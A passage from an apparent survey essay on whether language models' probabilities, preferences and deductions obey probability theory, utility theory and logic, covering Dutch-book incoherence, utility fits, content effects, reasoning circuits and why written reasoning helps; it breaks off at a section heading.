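Here, probability theory is part of a description of how answers go wrong, and that description predicts the direction of the errors. A rival theory, which adds random noise to coherent probabilities, predicts the same pattern, and a machine that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce it. The pattern doesn't always appear. In the stock example, the separate ranges add up to less than the combined range, whereas the Bayesian Sampler predicts that they add up to more. In Potash's hardest problems, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers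 were higher on average than the combined ones, and Gemini's were lower.

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of their questions, so random sampling explains little of its incoherence. When they asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. The model may have coherent underlying estimates that it expresses badly in separate answers, or it may form coherent estimates only when it sees the related events together and can adjust each number to fit the others. We can't tell which is true from the answers alone.

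Text prediction is another source of inconsistent answers. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) states this as a theorem. For example, training text might come from two authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. If the believer wrote 80% of the formal passages and the denier wrote 80% of the informal ones, a perfect predictor affirms the claim with probability 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. If the model trades at these probabilities, a bettor can buy a ticket from it that pays $100 if the claim is true for $20 after an informal question, sell it an identical ticket for $80 after a formal one, and keep $60 whether or not the claim is true. More data won't remove the gap, because both probabilities already predict the text perfectly.

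This explains well why a model might answer differently when only the question's format changes. Dragonevskiy measured this in small open models by asking the same thing as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. A bettor could use the differences in Qwen2.5-7B's answers to guarantee an average profit of 6.4 cents per dollar. The result fits the theorem but doesn't confirm it, since a model might understand one format better.

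### Coherence and accuracy

A model can satisfy many of the rules of coherence by being confident about everything, as long as it also confidently denies the opposite. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent. Dragonevskiy found a less extreme case in Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers within a single format were often almost perfectly coherent but were also nearly all close to 0 or 1.

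Incoherence does guarantee some error. If a model's direct answer and its combined answer are far apart, at least one of them must be far from the correct probability. In each of the seven models Potash tested, the size of the gap correlated with the size of the direct answer's error, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62. A user who doesn't know the correct answer can therefore use incoherence as a warning, but not to tell which answer to trust. Where the gap was large, Gemini's combined answer was usually closer to the truth, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the direct answer had the smaller average error.

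Moving incoherent answers to the nearest coherent set always reduces their squared error, as it did for the credences in rain, but it does not always increase the number of right answers. Suppose a model gives a true statement a probability of 0.6 in one wording and 0.3 in another. Replacing both with 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.65 to 0.605, but both answers are now below 0.5, so neither is right. When Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's answers in this way, the proportion of right answers rose by 8.5 percentage points for statements paired with their negations and fell by 3.3 points for pairs of paraphrases.

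### Preferences that fit a utility function

Stated preferences can be incoherent too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested them in 23 models using 500 descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot." They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

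P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

For example, if the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by a general knowledge test. Circular preferences, like those of the academic with three contracts, appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked an open question, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they grow.

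Some of these values were alarming, even though the preferences were coherent enough to fit a utility function. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should still prefer that outcome after it is improved. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes and counted how often a model's preference never fell as the versions became more desirable.

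This happened in 59.5% of cases on average across 16 model configurations, although the models almost always ranked the versions correctly when comparing them directly. Larger models were not reliably better. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The test is strict because one small dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure, even if the curve rises overall, as most did. The test is also lenient, because a model whose answers don't respond to the improvements produces a flat line and passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but also the fewest cases with a statistically clear upward trend. These results are strong evidence against the claim that current models have a precise and stable utility for every outcome, and weaker evidence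 against the claim that they have a rough ordering of outcomes.

Other tests from 2026 support a similar conclusion. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models largely satisfy the axioms of utility theory but tend to choose by position when two options are nearly identical. Mazeika and colleagues average the results over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked option A would look indifferent in their data. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements of people's preferences, such as how much someone would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single utility function could reproduce the answers.

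Even a utility function that fits a model's choices well may not predict what the model does outside the test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers offered models outcomes they appeared to prefer as a reward for good work, and none reliably did better work. Direct encouragement did change the quality of their work, so they were capable of improving. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports more success. Utilities inferred from models' choices of action under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Utility theory may therefore help predict a model's decisions when the test resembles them.

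### Risky choices with and without written reasoning

Choices between gambles are a simpler test, because the researcher supplies the probabilities. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, gave GPT-4o and other models nearly 10,000 such choices that people had already made, and asked what a person would choose. When GPT-4o answered immediately, its predictions correlated at 0.28 with the option of higher expected value. When it reasoned in writing first, the correlation rose to 0.94. The correlation for people's actual choices was 0.48, so written reasoning made GPT-4o's predictions much more rational than the choices people made. The results were similar when the researchers asked GPT-4o to choose for itself while simulating a participant.

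Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, had 20 models choose between gambles for themselves. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. The correlations for ordinary conversational models were below 0.5, and their choices often changed with the order of the options or when the options were described as losses instead of gains. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of this difference. However, the study used variations on only three pairs of gambles.

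Choices can be coherent without maximising expected payoff. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 10% chance of $100 gives up $5 on average, but violates no axiom if a small certain gain is worth enough to them. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms directly, and found that models complied with them more often when they reasoned before answering.

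The reasoning model studied in most detail, a small version of Qwen3, was still strongly averse to unknown odds. Suppose an agent would rather bet on a coin known to be fair than on drawing red from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. It may simply think red is unlikely. But if it also prefers the coin to a bet on black, no single credence explains both choices, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely.

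Written reasoning seems to help most when a problem calls for a calculation. A model can work out that 10% of $100 is $10 and compare that with $5. It has no such method for comparing a slightly freer society with a much richer one. Ajayi and colleagues found some of the lowest scores on questions about personal freedom and religion, and they suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. A model that is coherent about gambles may therefore have learned to apply a textbook formula that may not influence its other choices.

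### Whether incoherence counts against the theory

These results show that language models' answers do not obey the probability axioms exactly, but the researchers needed the axioms to find the errors. The answers to three questions, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, conflict only because of the rule that the probability of "either range" is the sum of the separate probabilities.

Common sense is probably enough to notice the mistake when there are only three numbers. With 14 events, or the 44 that Andrews and Sarkar used for a pair of stocks, someone relying on common sense can find particular conflicts but can't establish that none are left. By de Finetti's theorem, if the largest guaranteed profit is zero, the numbers don't contradict each other. Evaluation therefore needs the formal theory, at least for anything longer than a few related questions.

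To explain a model's answers, though, the theory has to do more than measure their errors. It might predict which answers are unreliable, as Potash's gaps do to some extent, and the evidence for this is good. Or it might be combined with an account of sampling to predict the direction of the errors, as Zhu and Griffiths attempted. That worked for models from 2023, but there is a simpler competing explanation, and Gemini and Haiku make opposite errors, which suggests that one account won't cover every model.

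The choice of theory also affects what counts as an error. Some decision theorists think it is reasonable to avoid unknown odds and have developed weaker axioms that permit it. By their standard, Qwen3's preference for the coin may not be a mistake.

### Training models to be coherent

If developers can measure incoherence, they can also penalise it during training. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes doing this with the Dutch book measure and two similar ones for choices. One of these applies to shopping. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and pears $2, it buys two apples and four pears. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the model's choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other.

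A model might spend its $10 budget on one basket of goods and later spend the same amount on another, when each time it could have had the other basket for $8. It has then rejected each basket in favour of the other, and a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat implies that no sensible utility function explains these choices. Each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A second measure tests whether a model's investments under uncertainty fit a single set of credences and a single utility function. Developers need no correct answers or human ratings to calculate any of the penalties, so they could generate any number of problems cheaply.

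Andrews reviews several training experiments by other researchers but reports no new ones. In one, Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for accurate forecasts of real events, and its forecasts also became more coherent, though the training didn't reward coherence directly. This suggests that developers may get some coherence from training for accuracy alone.

Dragonevskiy tested a Dutch book penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The first attempt combined ordinary training on facts with a penalty for only two kinds of conflict: between a statement and its negation, and between two formats of the same question. Incoherence fell sharply, but in half of the four runs the model became much worse at answering questions. Some of the failed versions gave everything a probability near 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative. Others gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with one another but didn't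 match the facts.

The next version added a penalty for the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, on statements with known answers. In ten runs, the typical guaranteed profit from betting on a statement and its negation was 0.0015, compared with 0.28 after training on facts alone. Accuracy on new facts was about the same, at 85% compared with 83%. Coherence also improved on a type of inference the penalty didn't cover: one thing is larger than a second and the second is larger than a third, so the first is larger than the third.

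The squared-distance penalty produced part of the improvement on negations, but only the Dutch book penalty made answers agree across formats. The method also worked on a small model from another family. One of four runs on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 collapsed. Different settings avoided this in a few later runs, but nobody has shown that the method works on a model of the size people normally use. The tests also used short statements built from templates, which are much easier to check for conflicts than ordinary conversation.

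Andrews says that coherence can't be the only goal of training. A penalty for incoherence would correct a model that valued lives inconsistently, but not one that consistently valued an American life at a tenth of a Japanese one.

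## Whether models' deductions follow logic

An argument can be valid and still have a false conclusion. Take the argument that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. It is valid because if both premises were true, every canine would be both a cat and a dog. Someone judging validity should ignore the fact that no real dog is a cat, but people often fail to do this. Psychologists call the influence of an argument's subject matter on judgements of its logic a content effect.

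### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for content effects in people and in five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. They illustrate the effect with two syllogisms, which are arguments about three categories with two premises and a conclusion:

- Every student reads, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays.
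- Every student reads, and some readers are professors, so some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays or teach may not be students. People accept the one about essays much more often. In a 1983 experiment, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. All five models were also more accurate when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity.

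Content matters in the Wason selection task too. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To test the rule, a person should turn over D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 can break it. Many people choose D and 3. They do better when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, because it is easy to see that a 16-year-old's drink needs checking. Realistic rules clearly helped three of the five models and may have helped the other two.

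Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten later models on syllogisms of every type, with true and false conclusions. Two of the models judged validity correctly this often:

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
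| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |

When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, misleading conclusions lowered its accuracy by 39 percentage points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones. The researchers measure the content effect as the average of these two drops, 35 points. Written reasoning reduced the effect to about 10 points in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to less than 2 in Qwen3-14B.

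To find a cause of content effects, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over the arguments it called valid and subtracted the average for those it called invalid. Adding this difference to the model's activity pushes it towards answering "valid". They calculated the same kind of difference between single statements the model called true and those it called false. Pushing a model towards "true" also made it call more arguments valid, and pushing it towards "valid" made it call more statements true. The two differences had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means they have the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. Content effects also tended to be larger for models and prompts with a higher similarity.

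This is good evidence that the two judgements share something inside the network, but this overlap may not cause the mistakes. The researchers measured the activity at the last token before the answer, and both "valid" and "true" express approval, so some of the overlap may come from the word the model is about to write. The overlap was about as large when models reasoned in writing, although the content effect was much smaller. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training text, since most valid arguments people write also have true premises.

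### A formal theory of human fallacies

Some mistakes don't depend on whether the conclusion is believable. Suppose a woman is either quiet and clever, or tall and athletic, and you learn that she is quiet. Many people conclude that she is clever, but she could be tall, athletic and quiet without being clever.

The erotetic theory of reasoning, which Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas developed, explains such mistakes. "Erotetic" means "to do with questions". According to the theory, people treat the premises as raising a question and settle on an answer too early:

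1. The first premise gives two alternatives, {quiet, clever} and {tall, athletic}. The reasoner takes them as possible answers to the question of what she is like.
2. "She is quiet" matches part of {quiet, clever} and no part of {tall, athletic}. The reasoner treats this as an answer and drops {tall, athletic}.
3. Only {quiet, clever} is left, so the reasoner concludes that she is clever.

Logic requires adding "quiet" to both alternatives instead, which gives {quiet, clever} and {quiet, tall, athletic}. The second leaves open whether she is clever. A person who asked "Could she be quiet and also tall and athletic?" would notice this and avoid the mistake. The theory's supporters have proved that a reasoner who asks enough such questions reaches the conclusions that classical logic allows. The theory is therefore a formal theory of how people actually reason, with logic as a special case.

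In another problem, either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because John could have a queen and someone else a jack. But Sally's king matches the alternative in which Mary has an ace, so the theory predicts that people will conclude that she does, and 60% of those asked did.

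In *Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) generated 383 problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, using software based on the theory. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory, so that ordinary knowledge would not help or interfere. They asked 38 models what followed from the premises and told them that the answer might be nothing. The models gave logically correct answers 41% of the time on average, with a range from 19% to 92%.

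The researchers measured general capability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In more capable models, a larger share of the wrong answers were the ones the theory predicts (a rank correlation of 0.36). Correctness on these problems was almost uncorrelated with capability.

Richardson and colleagues' evidence suggests that when a more capable model is wrong, its mistake is somewhat more likely to be one the theory predicts. They draw a broader conclusion, that more capable models become more likely to make human-like errors, but they found no significant relationship between capability and how often models gave the predicted wrong answers. The share of errors that are of the predicted kind can rise even if their number doesn't. If a less capable model makes 200 errors and a more capable one makes 100, and each makes 40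 of the predicted kind, the share rises from 20% to 40%. The paper classes errors as human-like because the theory predicts them, not because people made them on the same problems.

The theory also implies that the order of the premises matters, although in logic it does not. If "she is quiet" comes first, there are no alternatives to drop yet. Reversing the premises turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, and 20% of the fallacies made by Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model. Some of these answers might have changed anyway, because the researchers had selected problems the models had just got wrong. But most models improved by more than chance would explain, and a theory that ignores order couldn't have predicted this.

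The models in this test date from spring 2025 or earlier, and those trained to reason had 2,400 tokens for thinking. Newer models with more tokens to check alternatives may therefore do much better.

### Learning a rule from examples

People also have to work out rules that nobody has told them. In one experiment, participants learned an invented word such as "wudsy", which applied to some coloured shapes but not others. They saw up to five objects at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and found out which choices were right before seeing the next set. The rule could be simple, like "blue", or combine features, like "blue or small, but not both". It could also depend on the other objects, like "the same shape as a yellow object".

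Until recently, a Bayesian model called a probabilistic language of thought best explained people's choices when they infer rules about shapes from examples. It builds candidate rules from logical concepts such as "and", "or" and "not", and updates the probability of each rule as examples arrive. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models the same task, with the shapes described in words. Across four experiments, the language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well as the Bayesian model did. The language models also made different predictions about the rules people infer, and Loo and colleagues conclude that they probably don't just implement the Bayesian model.

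This close fit is evidence against the claim, made by Fodor and Pylyshyn among others, that only a system built from symbols could explain such learning. But it doesn't yet explain the learning itself. The Bayesian model specifies which concepts it uses and how it combines them, while nobody can determine this from a language model's weights. The language models had also learned from text by people who already used "and", "or" and "not", so their success doesn't show that these concepts are unnecessary. Loo and colleagues think the models may contain a new theory of human logical concepts, but researchers would have to extract it from the network before they could compare it with the old one.

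### A circuit for syllogisms

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) tried to find out what happens inside GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, when it draws a conclusion. They gave it prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to C than to B.

The researchers then broke the argument by replacing the second B with a new letter, as in "All A are B. All D are C." They copied activity from the intact prompt into the broken one, a piece at a time, to see which parts of the network restored the preference for C. Their results suggest a process with four stages:

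1. Some attention heads find that "A are" was followed by B earlier in the prompt, and push the model towards repeating B.
2. Other heads detect that B appears twice.
3. A head in the network's middle layers uses this information to lower the score of B.
4. Later heads carry the remaining candidate, C, to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the answer.

When the researchers disabled everything except the heads in this circuit, the model did as well as before on arguments made of letters. Disabling the circuit made it do worse. The circuit also worked with other wordings, such as "each A is B". It was still necessary for arguments with ordinary words, but it was no longer sufficient when the premises were false, as in an argument that all pilots are blond because all people are.

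Another test shows how content affects deduction. The choice between B and C shouldn't depend on what A is. When the researchers replaced A with another letter, the gap between the scores of B and C stayed the same on average. When A was a word such as "pilots", replacing it shrank the gap by 0.66 on average, though the effect varied a lot between examples.

Fifteen forms of syllogism are valid without further assumptions. GPT-2 Medium was right at least 60% of the time on only four, and the circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four. The model was right less than a quarter of the time on seven others. Kim and colleagues found similar patterns in several other small models, but the Qwen models suppressed the repeated term at a different point in the text. They describe the circuit as a mechanism for correcting an error, which they note is unlike how human experts apply rules of inference.

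### Propositional logic and longer deductions

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied four larger models on problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". The answer is "True", and it becomes "False" if B is changed to true. The problems covered eleven rules of propositional logic and took one or two steps. Chen and colleagues report four patterns:

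- **Stages.** The facts matter most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. The order is the same when the expression comes before the facts in the prompt.
- **Gathering points.** Information collects at the tokens that end each part, such as the "False" in "B is False".
- **Looking back.** The model continues to use the facts in later layers, and does so more on harder problems (an average correlation of 0.45 between difficulty and this use).
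- **Specialised heads.** Some attention heads mark the boundaries between parts, others move information within a part, and others retrieve the truth values.

When the researchers disabled the most important heads of all three kinds in Qwen3-14B, its accuracy fell from 95% to 53%, about chance. Disabling other heads at random had almost no effect. The evidence is weaker for the other families, because disabling random heads also damaged Mistral-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B was right only 60% of the time to begin with.

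Chen and colleagues analysed only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after a fact was changed. Llama and Mistral did so on between 35% and 40% of problems. Random guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of these models' apparent reasoning successes may be luck. The researchers also don't know what the feed-forward steps calculate. They can locate where the model uses "A is True" and "B is False", but they don't know how it takes the step that a rule of logic describes, from these facts to the value of "not A or not B".

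A model that writes out a longer deduction must make several choices. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) found that models were least certain about three of them: which known fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. For instance, a model that knows A and F might use A first and then choose the rule "if A then D".

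Nguyen and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differed only in a fact or rule that affected one of these choices. They then copied the activity of selected attention heads from one prompt to the other. Copying the activity of about 3% of a model's heads restored nearly all of its original preference for a fact or rule, and 60 to 85% of its preference for adding or not adding a fact. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and this function was more widely distributed.

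Disabling the main heads for all three choices, again about 3% of the total, reduced the proportion of correct steps to nearly zero, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and about 50% in Llama-3.1-8B. The models still wrote in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense. Disabling random heads did much less damage. Scores on a general knowledge test also fell, though by less, so these heads are not used only for deduction. The researchers acknowledge that setting a head's activity to zero can also disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the head's usual function.

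Researchers can explain much smaller networks more completely. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a two-layer network on problems that list five rules, such as K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E, and ask whether A → E follows. When trained on written steps, the network learned to look up the rule that starts with A, write "A → B", look up the rule that starts with B, and continue until the chain reached E or broke. There are about 469 billion possible problems, so the network could not have memorised the answers. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that a small network's success doesn't show that large models work the same way. They add that studies of large models often can't rule out statistical shortcuts that only approximate logic.

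### Arithmetic with many narrow heuristics

Arithmetic is a useful comparison because everyone agrees on the rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They found a circuit that accounted for 96% of Llama-3-8B's performance and needed only about 1.5% of the neurons in the later layers.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the scores of matching answers. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of results that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of results between 140 and 165. The right answer, 158, is then the only result whose score all three raise, although no neuron has carried out the subtraction.

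Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other heuristics still supported the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

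Other researchers disagree, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps, one of which reports that models use real algorithms. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that models add numbers somewhat as one adds hours on a clock, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The two accounts may be more similar than they sound. A neuron that favours results ending in 8 provides the same information as one position on a ten-hour clock, and several clocks with different numbers of hours can together identify a number exactly.

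Heuristics can also explain where models go wrong. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), models that add from left to right check only one digit ahead for a carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, which suggests there is nothing to carry. But the units add up to 12, which makes the tens 10 and the first digit of the answer 4. A model that checks only the tens can't determine this when it writes the first digit.

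Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, compared a heuristic account with the correct rule. They asked models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The correct rule is to convert both to the same unit. A model could instead combine two cues, the size of the numbers (110 is larger than 1.2) and the size of the units (a metre is larger than a centimetre).

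The researchers used each account to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer. For metric lengths in general, the correct difference in size explained 69% of the variation in the model's preferences. When the two lengths were close, that difference explained only 2%, while the directions of the two cues explained 76%. Changing the activity that represented the cues also shifted the model's answers more than changing the activity for converted lengths. Someone who tested only easy comparisons might well have concluded that the model converts units.

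### What would make a circuit an inference rule

Researchers need to know a rule and decide what counts as a match before they can say that a circuit implements it. This is difficult even for the syllogism about A, B and C. Kim and colleagues count C as correct and B as wrong, but "all A are B" also follows from the premises because it is one of them. People expect a conclusion to tell them something new, which is a sensible reason to prefer C, but that expectation isn't a rule of logic.

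The premises "All A are B" and "All C are B" don't imply that all A are C, but a mechanism that only suppressed the repeated term would still choose C. All fifteen forms that Kim and colleagues tested were valid, so their results can't show whether the circuit would make this mistake. If it would, it only imitates the rule that if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C.

Whether an induction head counts as applying a rule of inference or as making an error depends on what the task requires, not on the head itself. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In Maltoni and Ferrara's network, they continue "A →" with B because the prompt contains the rule A → B, which is a correct step in a deduction. In GPT-2 Medium, similar heads continue "all A are" with B, which is an error in that task, and the rest of the circuit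 has to counteract it.

A stricter criterion is whether the circuit's intermediate results behave as the rule's would. In the problem with C = (not A or not B), suppose a researcher finds activity that seems to represent "not B" and switches it from true to false. If A is true, the answer should change from "True" to "False". If A is false, "not A" is already true, so the answer should stay the same. If a circuit passed this test for every combination of values, there would be good reason to say it implements "or", but researchers must already know how "or" works to run the test.

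Researchers who propose heuristic accounts also rely on the rule in practice, although they deny that the model follows it. Sasaki and colleagues call a cue a heuristic if comparing by that cue alone sometimes gives the wrong result. Nikankin and colleagues count a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the problems that most strongly activate it overlap sufficiently with the problems the heuristic covers, using a threshold of 0.6. They admit that they chose the types of heuristic themselves and that the model may divide up the problems differently.

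If a researcher dropped the rule and listed the inputs that activate each neuron, the list would be enough to predict what the neuron does, but not to explain what those inputs have in common. For numbers up to 1,000, 25,916 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180. "The result is between 150 and 180" is a short description of that list only to someone who knows what subtraction is. No number of such lists would show which of the model's final answers are wrong.

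### Logic, a descriptive theory or neither

Evaluating a model's deductions requires a normative theory, but not necessarily standard modern logic. The argument that some dogs are cats is valid only if at least one canine exists. Modern logic doesn't assume this, and counts "all canines are cats" as true if there are no canines. Bertolazzi and colleagues follow the older tradition and assume that every category has members. A model that rejected the argument would therefore be correct under modern logic. This difference between the two logics can't explain the content effect, though, because the arguments with true and false conclusions had the same forms, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument whose conclusion was true.

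Which theory best predicts a model's answers depends on the problem and on whether the model reasons in writing first. When Qwen3-14B does, logic alone predicts its verdicts on syllogisms with about 97% accuracy. When it answers immediately, predicting its verdicts well also requires knowing whether the conclusion is true. On problems designed to cause fallacies, logic can't predict which wrong answer a model will give, but the erotetic theory predicts a specific one. Its predictions are informative because they could easily be wrong, but the modest correlation with capability doesn't establish that models reason by asking questions and answering them too early. A network that had learned from people's fallacious arguments could make the same mistakes by another process.

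None of these theories alone describes the mechanism. No one predicted from logic that GPT-2 Medium would reach "all A are C" by suppressing B, and the erotetic theory doesn't cover attention heads. Researchers had to find the circuit by intervening on the network. They used logic to choose the interventions, since replacing the second B is informative only because it breaks the link that makes the argument valid.

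Researchers have so far found circuits only in open models with at most 70 billion weights, mostly using short, artificial problems. Even a model that writes computer-checked proofs could choose its steps with thousands of narrow heuristics. If so, we should expect it to discard more failed attempts on problems that look unlike its training problems, even if the logic is no harder.

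## Why writing out steps helps, and whether the steps show how the answer was reached

Many of the models described so far did better when they reasoned in writing. For example, writing out steps almost eliminated the effect of a conclusion's believability on Qwen3-14B's judgements of validity, and brought some models' probabilities close to an ideal Bayesian's. This needs explaining, because a model gains no new information by writing "the ground is wet" in its chain of thought.

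### Chaining facts that rarely appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) proposes that writing out steps helps because training text describes the world in small, overlapping pieces. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but a page about a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital should therefore do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

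Suppose weather reports in the training text mention rain and wet ground, and sports reports mention wet ground and cancelled matches, but no text mentions both rain and cancelled matches. It rains on 20% of days. The ground is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of other days. Matches are cancelled 70% of the time when the ground is wet and 10% of the time when it is dry.

How likely is a cancellation on a rainy day? A model that answers directly has no examples to go on, so it might fall back on the overall rate of cancellations, which is about 30%. A model that considers the ground first can combine two things it has learned well:

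P(cancelled | rain) = Σ P(cancelled | ground) × P(ground | rain) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

The figure of 0.64 is correct if rain affects the match only through the ground. If rain also kept the referee at home, the figure would be too low.

A model that writes out its steps picks one case instead of calculating this sum. In nine attempts out of ten, it should write that the ground is wet and then give a cancellation a probability of 0.7. In the other, it should write that the ground is dry and give 0.1. The answers average 0.64, but each one is either 0.7 or 0.1, so Prystawski and colleagues averaged ten attempts.

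They prove a version of the claim for a chain of variables where the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. The proof assumes a training penalty that pulls every estimate slightly towards treating all values as equally likely. If two variables never appear together, nothing opposes this pull, and the direct estimate for a yes-or-no question is 0.5 whatever the true probability. A chained estimate is also pulled, but less, so its average is closer to the true probability.

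To test the idea on transformers, they built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables and 100 random links. In each world they picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and never let both variables in a pair appear in the same training sample. They then trained small transformers, each on a million samples from a single world. For some, each sample included only a cluster of closely linked variables. For others, it included nearly all the variables, or a cluster based on the links of a different world.

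The networks that had seen the right clusters estimated the held-out relationships much better when they wrote intermediate variables first. They did about as well when they chose the intermediate variables themselves as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit didn't come from extra text alone. Writing out steps made little difference for networks that had seen nearly everything at once. The networks with the wrong clusters hadn't learned reliable links to chain together.

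For strongly related pairs that did appear together in the local clusters, direct answers were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of at most 0.004. The theory therefore predicts that written steps should help on questions that connect topics people rarely discuss together. This is useful, although nobody knows exactly which topics appear together in a large model's training text.

The theory can't explain why steps help when everything relevant is already in the prompt. Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row, lists fifty instructions for rearranging them, and asks for the final order. The model doesn't have to connect distant topics, but most people would still want to write down the order after each instruction.

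### Problems too long for one pass

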